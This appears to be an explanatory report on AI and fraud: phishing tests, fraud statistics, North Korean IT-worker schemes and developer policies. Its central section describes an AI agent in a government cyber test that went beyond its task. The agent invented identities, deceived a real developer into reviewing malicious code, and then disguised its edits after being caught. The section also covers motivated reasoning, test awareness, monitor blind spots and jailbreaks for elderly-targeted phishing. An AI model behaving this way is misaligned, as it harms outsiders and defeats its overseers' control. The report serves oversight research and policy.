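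The subject of the email affected the click rate far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. A company that reports a falling click rate may just have sent less tempting emails.

The study is limited evidence against training because it covered a single employer, and most staff spent a minute or less on the training page. People who completed an interactive version were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The results show that the usual kind of training does little for staff who are free to ignore it. Better training might achieve more, but an employer would have to get people to pay attention to it.

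Reporting is also worth measuring, alongside clicks, because if one employee reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can warn everyone else. The Braunschweig experiment couldn't measure this benefit because staff had instructions to delete suspicious messages.

Warnings seem to work better in the short term. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more often when they had not been warned. In Figueiredo and colleagues' phone experiment, the strongest warning more than halved the share of participants who gave information away. But those participants read the warning just before answering the phone, and employees can't stay that alert all year.

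### Whether it is right to deceive staff

The best argument for realistic tests is that criminals give no warning. NIST notes that people tighten their security before an announced assessment and relax it afterwards, so it suggests leaving some tests unannounced. A rule that staff follow only when they expect a test would not have protected Tolworth from Joan.

However, these tests require the employer to lie to people who usually can't refuse to take part. NIST warns that a test aimed at an individual can embarrass that person if it succeeds. Repeated tests may also make staff distrust genuine messages, much as listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues doubted more real voices when convincing clones were mixed in. An employee who ignores a real email about sick pay because it looks like another test is also harmed, but click rates don't measure that harm.

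The purpose of the test makes a difference. If the aim is to teach, everyone has to be deceived, and the San Diego results suggest that they learn very little from it. If the aim is to find out whether a procedure works, a sample is enough. To estimate the share of staff who skip a check to within 10 percentage points, a company needs to test at most about

0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 96 people,

even if it employs thousands. Czybik and colleagues had a good reason to include more, because they were comparing several kinds of email, but an ordinary employer usually doesn't.

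A realistic test doesn't have to include every story a criminal might use, either. A false message about a child's accident would probably get many clicks, but it would frighten people and reveal little about the callback rule that the Wexcombe email wouldn't.

If Denise fails the test, Tolworth should ask her what made it hard to ring the supplier. Perhaps the number in the files is out of date, or her manager complains when payments are late. Punishing her could make the next fraud worse, because a clerk who fears for her job may wait before admitting that she has paid the wrong account, and those hours may be the bank's only chance to stop the payment.

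## The AI agent that invented identities during a UK test

Tolworth and its testers assumed in their agreement that a person would decide whom to deceive. In July 2026 an AI agent made that decision itself during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agent's task was to break into a simulated network. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, but it created several false identities on the open internet and used them to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code.

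AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted outside the task against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
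| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### What the agent did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that a computer in the exercise downloaded software from GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. It searched GitHub for projects that seemed to fit and chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the test.

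Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent proposed a change that contained hidden malicious code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how the agent researched the maintainers, opened accounts under invented names and used those accounts to endorse its own work. It also emailed the developers under false names. Someone with a fake LinkedIn persona might invent supporters in much the same way.

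A member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. After a public warning that the code was malicious, the agent altered its earlier posts, called the malicious part an accident and added endorsements timed to look like independent feedback. According to XenoSpectrum, it also tried to restore the malicious code while appearing to correct it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

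The false accounts failed because somebody examined the code, and the accounts' recommendations couldn't change what it did. But this was one attempt on one project, so it can't show how often such a campaign would succeed. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic also studied the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in one, the agent published a false payment confirmation page to spread malware, and in another it tried to log in to a real developer's account. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused its accounts, so a false identity created in one run remained available to the next. Because the nine affected runs weren't independent, 9 in 43, or 21%, isn't a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's natural rate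 of misconduct.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents went online through that access, not by breaking out of a sealed environment.

AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly. The instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed them couldn't succeed. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum. The error can't explain every case, because some agents acted outside the task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

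Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In the run with the false accounts, the agent's notes listed a few things as off limits, all of them parts of the network. NIST's example of an exclusion in a test by humans is also a system, a payroll database. Exclusions like these don't cover contact with people, such as a stranger on GitHub.

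These conditions are unusual, and AISI says it can't estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The Record reports that AISI began searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for anything similar. Anthropic also searched its own records. It already knew of four separate incidents in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet during tests. Anthropic says Claude reviewed 9.2 million records and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also describes an autonomous agent pressuring a maintainer outside testing. After he rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

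### What the model said about its targets

The agent had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", and in its first report AISI couldn't say how far the agent understood that they were real. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the decisive moment many times in a simulation.

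An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an outsider and that the internet connection was live. In some trials they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI simulated the outside world. In others they just asked it about the maintainer.

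With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say in most of its answers that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it was working instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials with 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing. When they added a section to the summary saying that the accounts belonged to real people and that Mythos 5 must not attack them, it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

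The prohibition therefore had far more effect than the 16 facts from which the model could have drawn the same conclusion. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, which is too high for a rule that protects strangers. The researchers note that an operator would usually put such a rule in the original instructions. A model might give it more weight there than in its own notes, but they didn't test this.

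When asked directly whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave poor reasons. Its most common reason was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI planted for the exercise, although many human programmers have such files. It also cited the match between the project's name and the theme of the exercise, even though it had searched for projects with matching names. Sometimes it argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a responsible test would never involve attacking one, which used an ethical rule to justify breaking it.

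Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion the model needs to finish its task shapes how it reads the evidence. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But when another AI reviewed the new evidence in 25 of these trials, it judged that the evidence pointed to a real maintainer in 18 and to a simulated one in only one.

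The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they lack detailed information about the training. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what determined its behaviour.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. All seven started from Mythos 5's summary, with the attack already under way, so those that continued it might not have started one themselves. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly contradicted their answers by attacking.

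### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the models would begin such attacks. Each challenge named a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
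|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

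The two scores of 0% mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical reasons for holding back, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs. It had already created a false identity in 54 of the 200 (27%), so delivery rates understate how often models invent people.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the model's attacks as a concern, because the targets were outside the task even within the simulation.

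Mythos 5's score is also a reason to be cautious about relying on pre-release testing. Anthropic had assessed its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but Opus 4.8 did much better in this test, even allowing for its unfinished runs.

Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, hardly ever attacked. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI says the models may simply have recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

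A rough calculation suggests that awareness alone is a demanding explanation. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects such a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If a is the share of runs in which it is suspicious, then

0.60 × (1 − a) = 0.003, so a = 0.995.

For test awareness alone to explain the improvement, the model would have to suspect a test in practically every run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the blogger cheema, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.1's choices in 35% of its audit records. Those records come from different scenarios, and AISI's may have been easier to recognise as tests. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. Better training therefore probably explains some of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. cheema objects that Anthropic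 reports how often its models are aware of a test without estimating how this changes their behaviour. The share of audit records in which awareness influenced the model's choices has since risen to 43% with Mythos 5.2.

The answer matters to anyone who uses an agent for security testing. A penetration test is an exercise, so the agent has good reason to think that the people it meets might be part of it. If a model behaves well only when it suspects that someone is evaluating its conduct, it may behave badly while testing another party's security.

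### Keeping a testing agent within its limits

A human tester who is unsure whether a target is allowed can ring the client, but an agent may decide for itself that it is, as Mythos 5 did. The test therefore needs limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Suppose Tolworth's testers give an AI agent the Wexcombe test, and Denise follows the rule by ringing the number in the files. A persistent agent might then pose as Denise and write to the real Alan Rudd at Keswick to look for another way in. If the testers' mail system delivers only to listed Tolworth addresses, Alan won't receive the message, whatever the agent has concluded about him.

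The testers could still let the agent do research by reading public pages, but prevent it from opening accounts, posting or sending files. With these limits, Mythos 5 could have found the GitHub project in July but not approached the maintainer. The test would be less realistic, because a criminal can do both, but leg-ups like those in bank tests could partly make up for that.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had also promised to check that each task could be solved by the intended route, which should remove one incentive for agents to look for another route.

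Monitoring has to cover the agent's actions as well as its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable. AISI discovered the July incident through unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first of the 19 actions had happened three days earlier.

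The Record reports that a smaller model summarising Mythos 5's reasoning refused at one point to continue, writing that it wouldn't help with plans involving social engineering. The refusal was an unintended warning, but similar ones appeared in only 15% to 45% of the replays, depending on the model, so an alarm based on them would have missed more than half of the runs.

Outsiders need protection even when a test mostly stays within its technical limits. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Testers can do this only if they have a record of every account, message and file the agent created. The legal position is less clear. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law, and received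 no immediate answer. A client's consent wouldn't have settled the legal question, because the maintainer was an outsider.

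## What is known about the scale of the crime

Any figure for "AI fraud" depends on who noticed the AI and what they counted, because fraud leaves much poorer records than the ones that let AISI replay its July incident. If Tolworth Pumps reported Joan Pell to the police, it wouldn't mention AI, even if a model had written every email.

Court cases are the best evidence of what happened in a particular fraud, because a prosecutor had to prove it or the defendant admitted it, but they are poor evidence of how common the fraud is. Even a guilty plea can leave the size of a fraud unclear, as in the OnlyFake case. Complaints come from many more people but contain only what the victims noticed. AI developers' reports on banned accounts can show exactly what somebody asked a model to do, but the developers choose the cases and can't see what fraudsters do with rival models or with open models on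 their own computers. Firms that sell identity checks have very large numbers, but these come from their own customers' data, which outsiders can't inspect, and the firms sell more checks when customers are worried.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2025, and the losses made up 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported.

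A complaint counts as "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, even if nobody has established that the fraudster used any. The total could therefore include someone who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading bot" that was just an ordinary web page showing invented profits, but it would leave out Denise's complaint.

The FBI's tables allow a comparison between complaints that mention AI and all complaints of the same type.

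| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of all such complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of all such losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
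| Business email fraud | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

Language models are very good at writing emails, yet the two crimes that depend most on email have the lowest shares of complaints mentioning AI. This is most likely because victims can't tell that AI wrote an email, whereas they can notice it in a video of a celebrity recommending an investment or remember it from the sales pitch. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved.

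Complaints to the FBI that mention AI report an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes a fraud more lucrative, because investment frauds, which cause large losses with or without AI, account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Without them, the averages are similar, at about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for other complaints.

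The separate crime types add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which is less than the official total. The FBI's figures for all crime have the same gap. About 240,000 of those complaints have no type in the table, probably because nobody classified them.

There is no year-on-year growth rate for AI-related complaints because the FBI introduced the label in 2025. The trend within that year is also unclear. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) reports more than 9,000 AI complaints in the first seven months, or about 1,300 a month. The full-year total implies roughly twice that rate from August to December. Fraudsters may have used more AI later in the year, or the analysts who apply the label may have become more thorough or added it to older complaints.

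Most victims also never file a complaint. The U.S. Treasury cites an estimate by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that fraud cost Americans up to $195.9 billion in 2024, about 15 times the reported $12.7 billion. That multiplier is an upper estimate for all fraud and does not correct for complaints in the wrong category, so applying it to the $893 million, which would give about $13.4 billion, is not reliable.

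### What banks report to the US Treasury

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) told them that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023. Many of the reports described forged or altered identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with such documents and used some of them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, which was also the purpose of Joan's bank account.

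Banks often found the forgeries when they re-examined the documents used to open an account, so the documents had already passed at least one check. Sometimes a reverse image search matched the customer's photograph to an online gallery of generated faces. Staff can spot most of the warning signs in the alert without judging a picture. A customer's documents may contradict one another, or the customer may keep reporting technical trouble during a live video check. Once the account is open, money may leave it as soon as it arrives.

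In an alert, FinCEN asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report that involved a deepfake. It planned to use these reports in a published analysis, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 12 publications, including the alert but not the analysis. Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. The public knows that reports of deepfakes rose, but not how many there were or how much they rose.

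A July 2026 FinCEN alert about student aid describes "ghost students", whom fraud rings enrol at colleges under stolen or partly invented identities to collect grants and loans (FinCEN, 2026). The rings may use AI to forge documents and chatbots to do the coursework. The alert gives no count of the cases that involved AI.

In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of romance-baiting with false cryptocurrency investments. It covers 33,904 reports and $12.7 billion in suspected activity between September 2023 and December 2025. The number of reports grew by an average of 10.9% a month, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Some of this growth probably came from banks learning to recognise and name the scam, because the period begins on the day FinCEN published its first alert about it. The $12.7 billion is the amount moved in suspicious transactions, not the amount lost, and the same dollar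 can pass through several accounts. FinCEN's announcement doesn't estimate how many of the scammers' false identities were AI-generated.

### Growth rates from firms that sell identity checks

Industry figures are far more dramatic. Sumsub, which checks customers' identities for other companies, found that "synthetic identity document fraud" rose by 195% worldwide between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Financial IT's *Fraudsters Turning to EU and from Traditional Forgery to AI-Generated Docs* (2025) explains that the term means documents made entirely with generative AI. TechRadar's *Synthetic ID document fraud is exploding worldwide thanks entirely to Generative AI* reports the 195% figure as a rise in synthetic identity fraud, a different crime that doesn't require AI.

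The increases started from low rates. Sumsub's *Synthetic Identity Document Fraud Surges 300% in the U.S* puts the rate of such documents at 2.17% in Ethiopia, the highest it lists, and at 0.80% in Turkey. A country that reached 1% after a rise of 195% would have started at 0.34%. That is 66 more forgeries in every 10,000 checks, which should concern a bank but sounds much smaller than a 195% rise.

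Sumsub's fraud rates are the share of verification attempts that its platform blocked, according to ITEdgeNews' *Identity Fraud Falls Slightly in Africa*. A forgery that fools the software isn't counted. The measured rise therefore combines two changes:

measured rise = change in the number of forgeries × change in the share detected.

A rise of 195% multiplies the count by 2.95. If the number of forgeries hadn't changed at all, the share that Sumsub detected would have had to grow by that factor. Since the later share can't exceed 100%, the earlier one could have been at most

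1 ÷ 2.95 ≈ 34%.

Better detection alone could explain the whole rise, but only if Sumsub was missing at least about two-thirds of AI-generated documents in early 2024. This is possible for a fairly new kind of forgery. More likely, detection improved and the number of forgeries also increased, but only Sumsub could separate the two effects.

Some of the reported growth in AI-generated documents may reflect changes in classification. TechRadar reports that in North America, AI-generated documents rose by 311% while conventional forgeries fell by 50%. If conventional forgeries had been about six times as common at the start, the total would not have changed. Forgers may have switched tools, or Sumsub's software may have begun to sort similar pictures differently. Documents are easy to misclassify. Many people described OnlyFake's as AI-generated, although they came mostly from templates. Relabelling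 can't fully explain the figures in Europe, where conventional forgeries rose too, by 33%.

Sumsub's *Identity Fraud Report 2025-2026* gives an overall fraud rate of 2.2% for 2025, down from 2.6% in 2024. The headline number from the same research was a 180% rise in "sophisticated" fraud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation*, Sumsub uses that word for attacks that combine several techniques, which may or may not include AI. The years are hard to compare because Sumsub's customers, detectors and categories can all change from one year to the next. Sampling error is not the problem, since the firm has data on more than four million fraud attempts (Sumsub's *Fraud Shifts to Complex Multi-Step Schemes in 2025*).

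Other firms disagree on whether fraud is rising. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) also reports a fall in suspected digital fraud, to 3.8% in 2025, although fraud in account creation rose. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) reports an 8% rise in the fraud rate across 116 billion online transactions. It also found that first-party fraud, in which customers cheat without posing as anyone else, was still the most commonly reported type. These firms count different events for different customers, so they could all be right.

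Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reports a 40% annual rise in injection attacks. The first figure is a share of attempts to cheat a face or similar check, not of all applicants. If 1% of a bank's applicants made such an attempt, deepfakes would account for two in every thousand applicants.

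### What synthetic identities cost

Estimates of the cost of synthetic identities differ even more. The firmest one covers only losses on unsecured credit in the United States. Mitek, which sells identity checks, and the advisory firm Datos Insights put these losses at $2.94 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. CFO Dive explains that unsecured credit includes credit cards, personal loans and other lending without collateral.

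Both articles give an annual growth rate of about 16%, but these losses grew more slowly than that:

(2.94 ÷ 1.8)^(1/5) ≈ 1.10, or about 10% a year.

American prices rose by roughly a quarter over those five years, so real growth was under 6% a year. The projection of just over $3.1 billion for 2026 would be a further rise of about 5%. The 16% may refer to something other than losses, such as attempts. Four in ten of the institutions surveyed said they were already seeing more attacks linked to AI, but that is their staff's impression, and the loss figures show no sudden acceleration.

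A figure of $35 billion also circulates, about 12 times as much. The two can both be right only if the larger one includes a great deal besides unpaid cards and loans. It could, because criminals also use synthetic identities for cheque fraud and for mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on. But those losses may already be in another total. Tolworth lost £40,000 to business email fraud, and the bank that held Joan's account may have lost nothing. If that account was in a synthetic name, someone could count the £40,000 under synthetic identities, under email fraud or under both.

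Several official figures look like estimates of the same problem and aren't.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $2.94 billion in 2025 | Lenders' losses on unsecured credit to synthetic identities |
| $186 million in 2025 | Losses that complainants reported to the FBI as identity theft |
| $1 billion in 2025 | Student aid fraud that the US Department of Education says it prevented |
| $12.7 billion from September 2023 to December 2025 | Suspicious transactions linked to cryptocurrency investment scams |

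None of them is an estimate of what AI added. A lender loses the same amount whichever tool made the driving licence.

### North Korean IT workers

Court records give a much clearer picture of one kind of false identity. To earn foreign currency, North Korea places thousands of programmers in remote jobs, and many of them work from China or Russia. Sanctions prevent American companies from knowingly hiring them, so they apply under other names, usually with the stolen or borrowed identity of a real American. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, often beside dozens of others in a "laptop farm". The worker controls it from abroad, so the employer sees a connection from an American address.

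Christina Chapman ran such a farm from her home in Arizona between 2020 and 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used the identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. That November the department announced guilty pleas from five other people, whose schemes had affected more than 136 companies. It had also charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024, alleging that they had earned at least $88 million over six years. A United Nations panel has estimated the programme's income at $250 million to $600 million a year.

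Chapman's scheme began two years before ChatGPT came out, so the fraud doesn't depend on generative AI, but AI has made parts of it easier. KnowBe4, a firm that trains companies' staff to recognise social engineering, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found no problems because the name belonged to a real person, and KnowBe4 became suspicious only when the new laptop started loading malicious software. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that produced CVs, cover letters and references for invented applicants, in a pattern resembling the North Korean scheme.

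A threat report that Anthropic published in August 2025 describes North Korean workers who seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude, yet kept jobs at large American companies. If that is typical, the regime no longer needs to spend years training each worker. But Anthropic judged the workers' abilities from their requests to Claude, and people who could manage without help would have made fewer requests.

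The FBI, without naming North Korea, describes job interviews in which the applicant's voice appeared to be faked, and the lips didn't match the words or a cough had no visible movement. Employment fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved almost $13 million in losses in 2025. The FBI says fake applicants generally seem to want access to a company's network, so the dollar losses are small. A company that received working software may not count the salary it paid as a loss, and damage from an intruder with a valid login may be recorded under another category or not at all. In January 2025 the FBI issued a notice about North Korean workers who extort employers with stolen data.

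### Whether AI creates new fraud or makes old fraud cheaper

Total fraud losses reported to the FBI did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Faster growth might be expected if AI had set off a wave of new fraud.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
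| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

This isn't conclusive. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom pushed up the early figures, and growth might have slowed further without AI. In dollars, the 2024 and 2025 increases were the largest in the table.

Business email fraud is a more specific test, since it consists largely of writing that models do well. The U.S. Treasury says complaints and losses from it were relatively stable over the three years to 2024. Complaints then rose from 21,422 to 24,768 in 2025, but remained about 2.5% of complaints of all kinds. AI may have made these emails cheaper and better without making the crime much more common. A fraudster still needs an account to receive the money and somebody to move it on, and the Treasury notes that foreign fraudsters often rely on people in the United States for this.

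Sumsub's own vice-president of sales, Jacob Thompson, takes the same view. In Financial IT's *‘Sophisticated Fraud’ Up 180% Globally and UK Deepfake Attacks Double, Warns Sumsub*, he says the visible shift is "not in how much fraud exists, but how efficiently it is executed". His comment deserves some weight because it is less alarming than his company's headline. It also fits the experiment at Braunschweig, where AI cut the cost of a click on a personalised email to about 30 cents.

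The argument that AI has created new kinds of fraud rests on things that were practically impossible before. Calls from a supposed relative in distress are an old scam, but a stranger can now speak in a particular grandchild's voice. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to callers who imitated a loved one in distress, and the FBI says criminals use voice cloning in this type of scam. A fraudster can now also attend a video check with another person's moving face. Other frauds, like those that He and colleagues simulated, target people's AI agents, which didn't exist a few years ago. All of these are real, but the reported losses are so far small compared with those from ordinary investment fraud.

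Student aid fraud shows why the two views are closer than they seem. A student must stay enrolled for 60% of the term to receive a full refund, so somebody has to do the coursework. FinCEN describes a woman in North Carolina who enrolled about 80 accomplices as students between roughly 2016 and 2023, then impersonated them to fake their attendance and assignments. Her scheme obtained more than $5 million in aid and needed no AI, but one person can fake only so many essays, and a chatbot largely removes that limit. The crime is the same, but a ring that could once manage 80 students might now manage 8,000, if it can find enough identities and bank accounts for them.

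## Safeguards in AI models and the dual-use problem

A company that runs a chatbot could refuse to write coursework for a ring of ghost students, but the ring's requests may look like those of honest students. Security testing raises the same difficulty. Tolworth's testers and the fraudster behind Joan Pell might both ask a model for the same email, in which a supplier announces a change of bank. Researchers call such a request dual-use.

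A little probability shows why reading the request more carefully may not help:

odds of a criminal after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a criminal sends this request ÷ chance that a tester does)

If criminals and testers are equally likely to send a request, receiving it doesn't change the odds that the sender is a criminal. Adding that the test is authorised changes little, since a criminal can write that too. The developer must either treat both customers alike or find evidence outside the request, such as the account's other activity or its owner's identity.

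### What the developers' rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibit fraud. They are less clear about security testers who deceive a company's employees with the company's permission.

| Developer | Impersonation and personas | False documents | Authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibits "fake personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" that mislead people about their origin | Prohibits "falsified documents including fake IDs, licenses, currency, government documents" | Permits work on computer systems "with the authorization of the system owner" |
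| OpenAI | Prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | No separate rule, but prohibits "illicit activities, goods, or services" | May grant exceptions case by case |
| Google | Prohibits impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | No separate rule, but prohibits fraud and illegal activity | No separate rule, but may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public" |

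Anthropic's exception for testers is in the section on computer systems, which prohibits gaining unauthorised access through technical attacks or social engineering. A separate section on fraud prohibits phishing and social engineering without any exception. The email from the fictional Wexcombe Fasteners tests whether a clerk follows a rule, so it isn't obvious which section applies. An authorised test isn't fraud, and Anthropic probably doesn't mean to prohibit it, but a careful testing firm would want Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

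The terms of OpenAI's access programme for security professionals are clearer. They list social engineering as abuse but permit authorised security testing. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits impersonation "without consent or legal right", which is similar to the condition Tolworth's testers had to meet before using Keswick's name or Alan Rudd's voice. Google's phrase "in order to deceive", read literally, would cover any test that impersonates someone, because such tests work by deceiving people.

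### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by giving them examples of such requests. In 2024 this training did little to prevent misuse. Heiding and colleagues easily got around the safeguards, and the models never refused to research the people the phishing emails would target.

The results for 2025 models were mixed. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent six models 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests stated a criminal purpose, while others gave a respectable purpose or none. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four request categories. Each model received only ten requests per category, so a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate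 of about 40% to 89%. Claude and GPT models wrote some of the emails that the researchers later sent to older volunteers, so even these two model families had produced usable text.

These figures depend on what counts as a failure. Another AI model judged the responses, with instructions to count any phishing message as a failure, even one with an educational disclaimer. But a novelist or a fraud trainer could have a good reason to make some of the requests that mentioned no crime. Some requests also claimed, more or less truthfully, to come from researchers.

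Developers report better results for their 2026 models. In OpenAI's test of difficult requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.934 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.997. If the score is the share of acceptable responses, failures fell from 66 in 1,000 to 3. The category covers much more than fraud, and OpenAI designed and scored the test itself. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to commit fraud as an agent, and that it is better at avoiding needless refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gives harmful answers to single harmful requests and has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless ones. Anthropic also says that in longer conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about the user's purpose earlier than previous models did.

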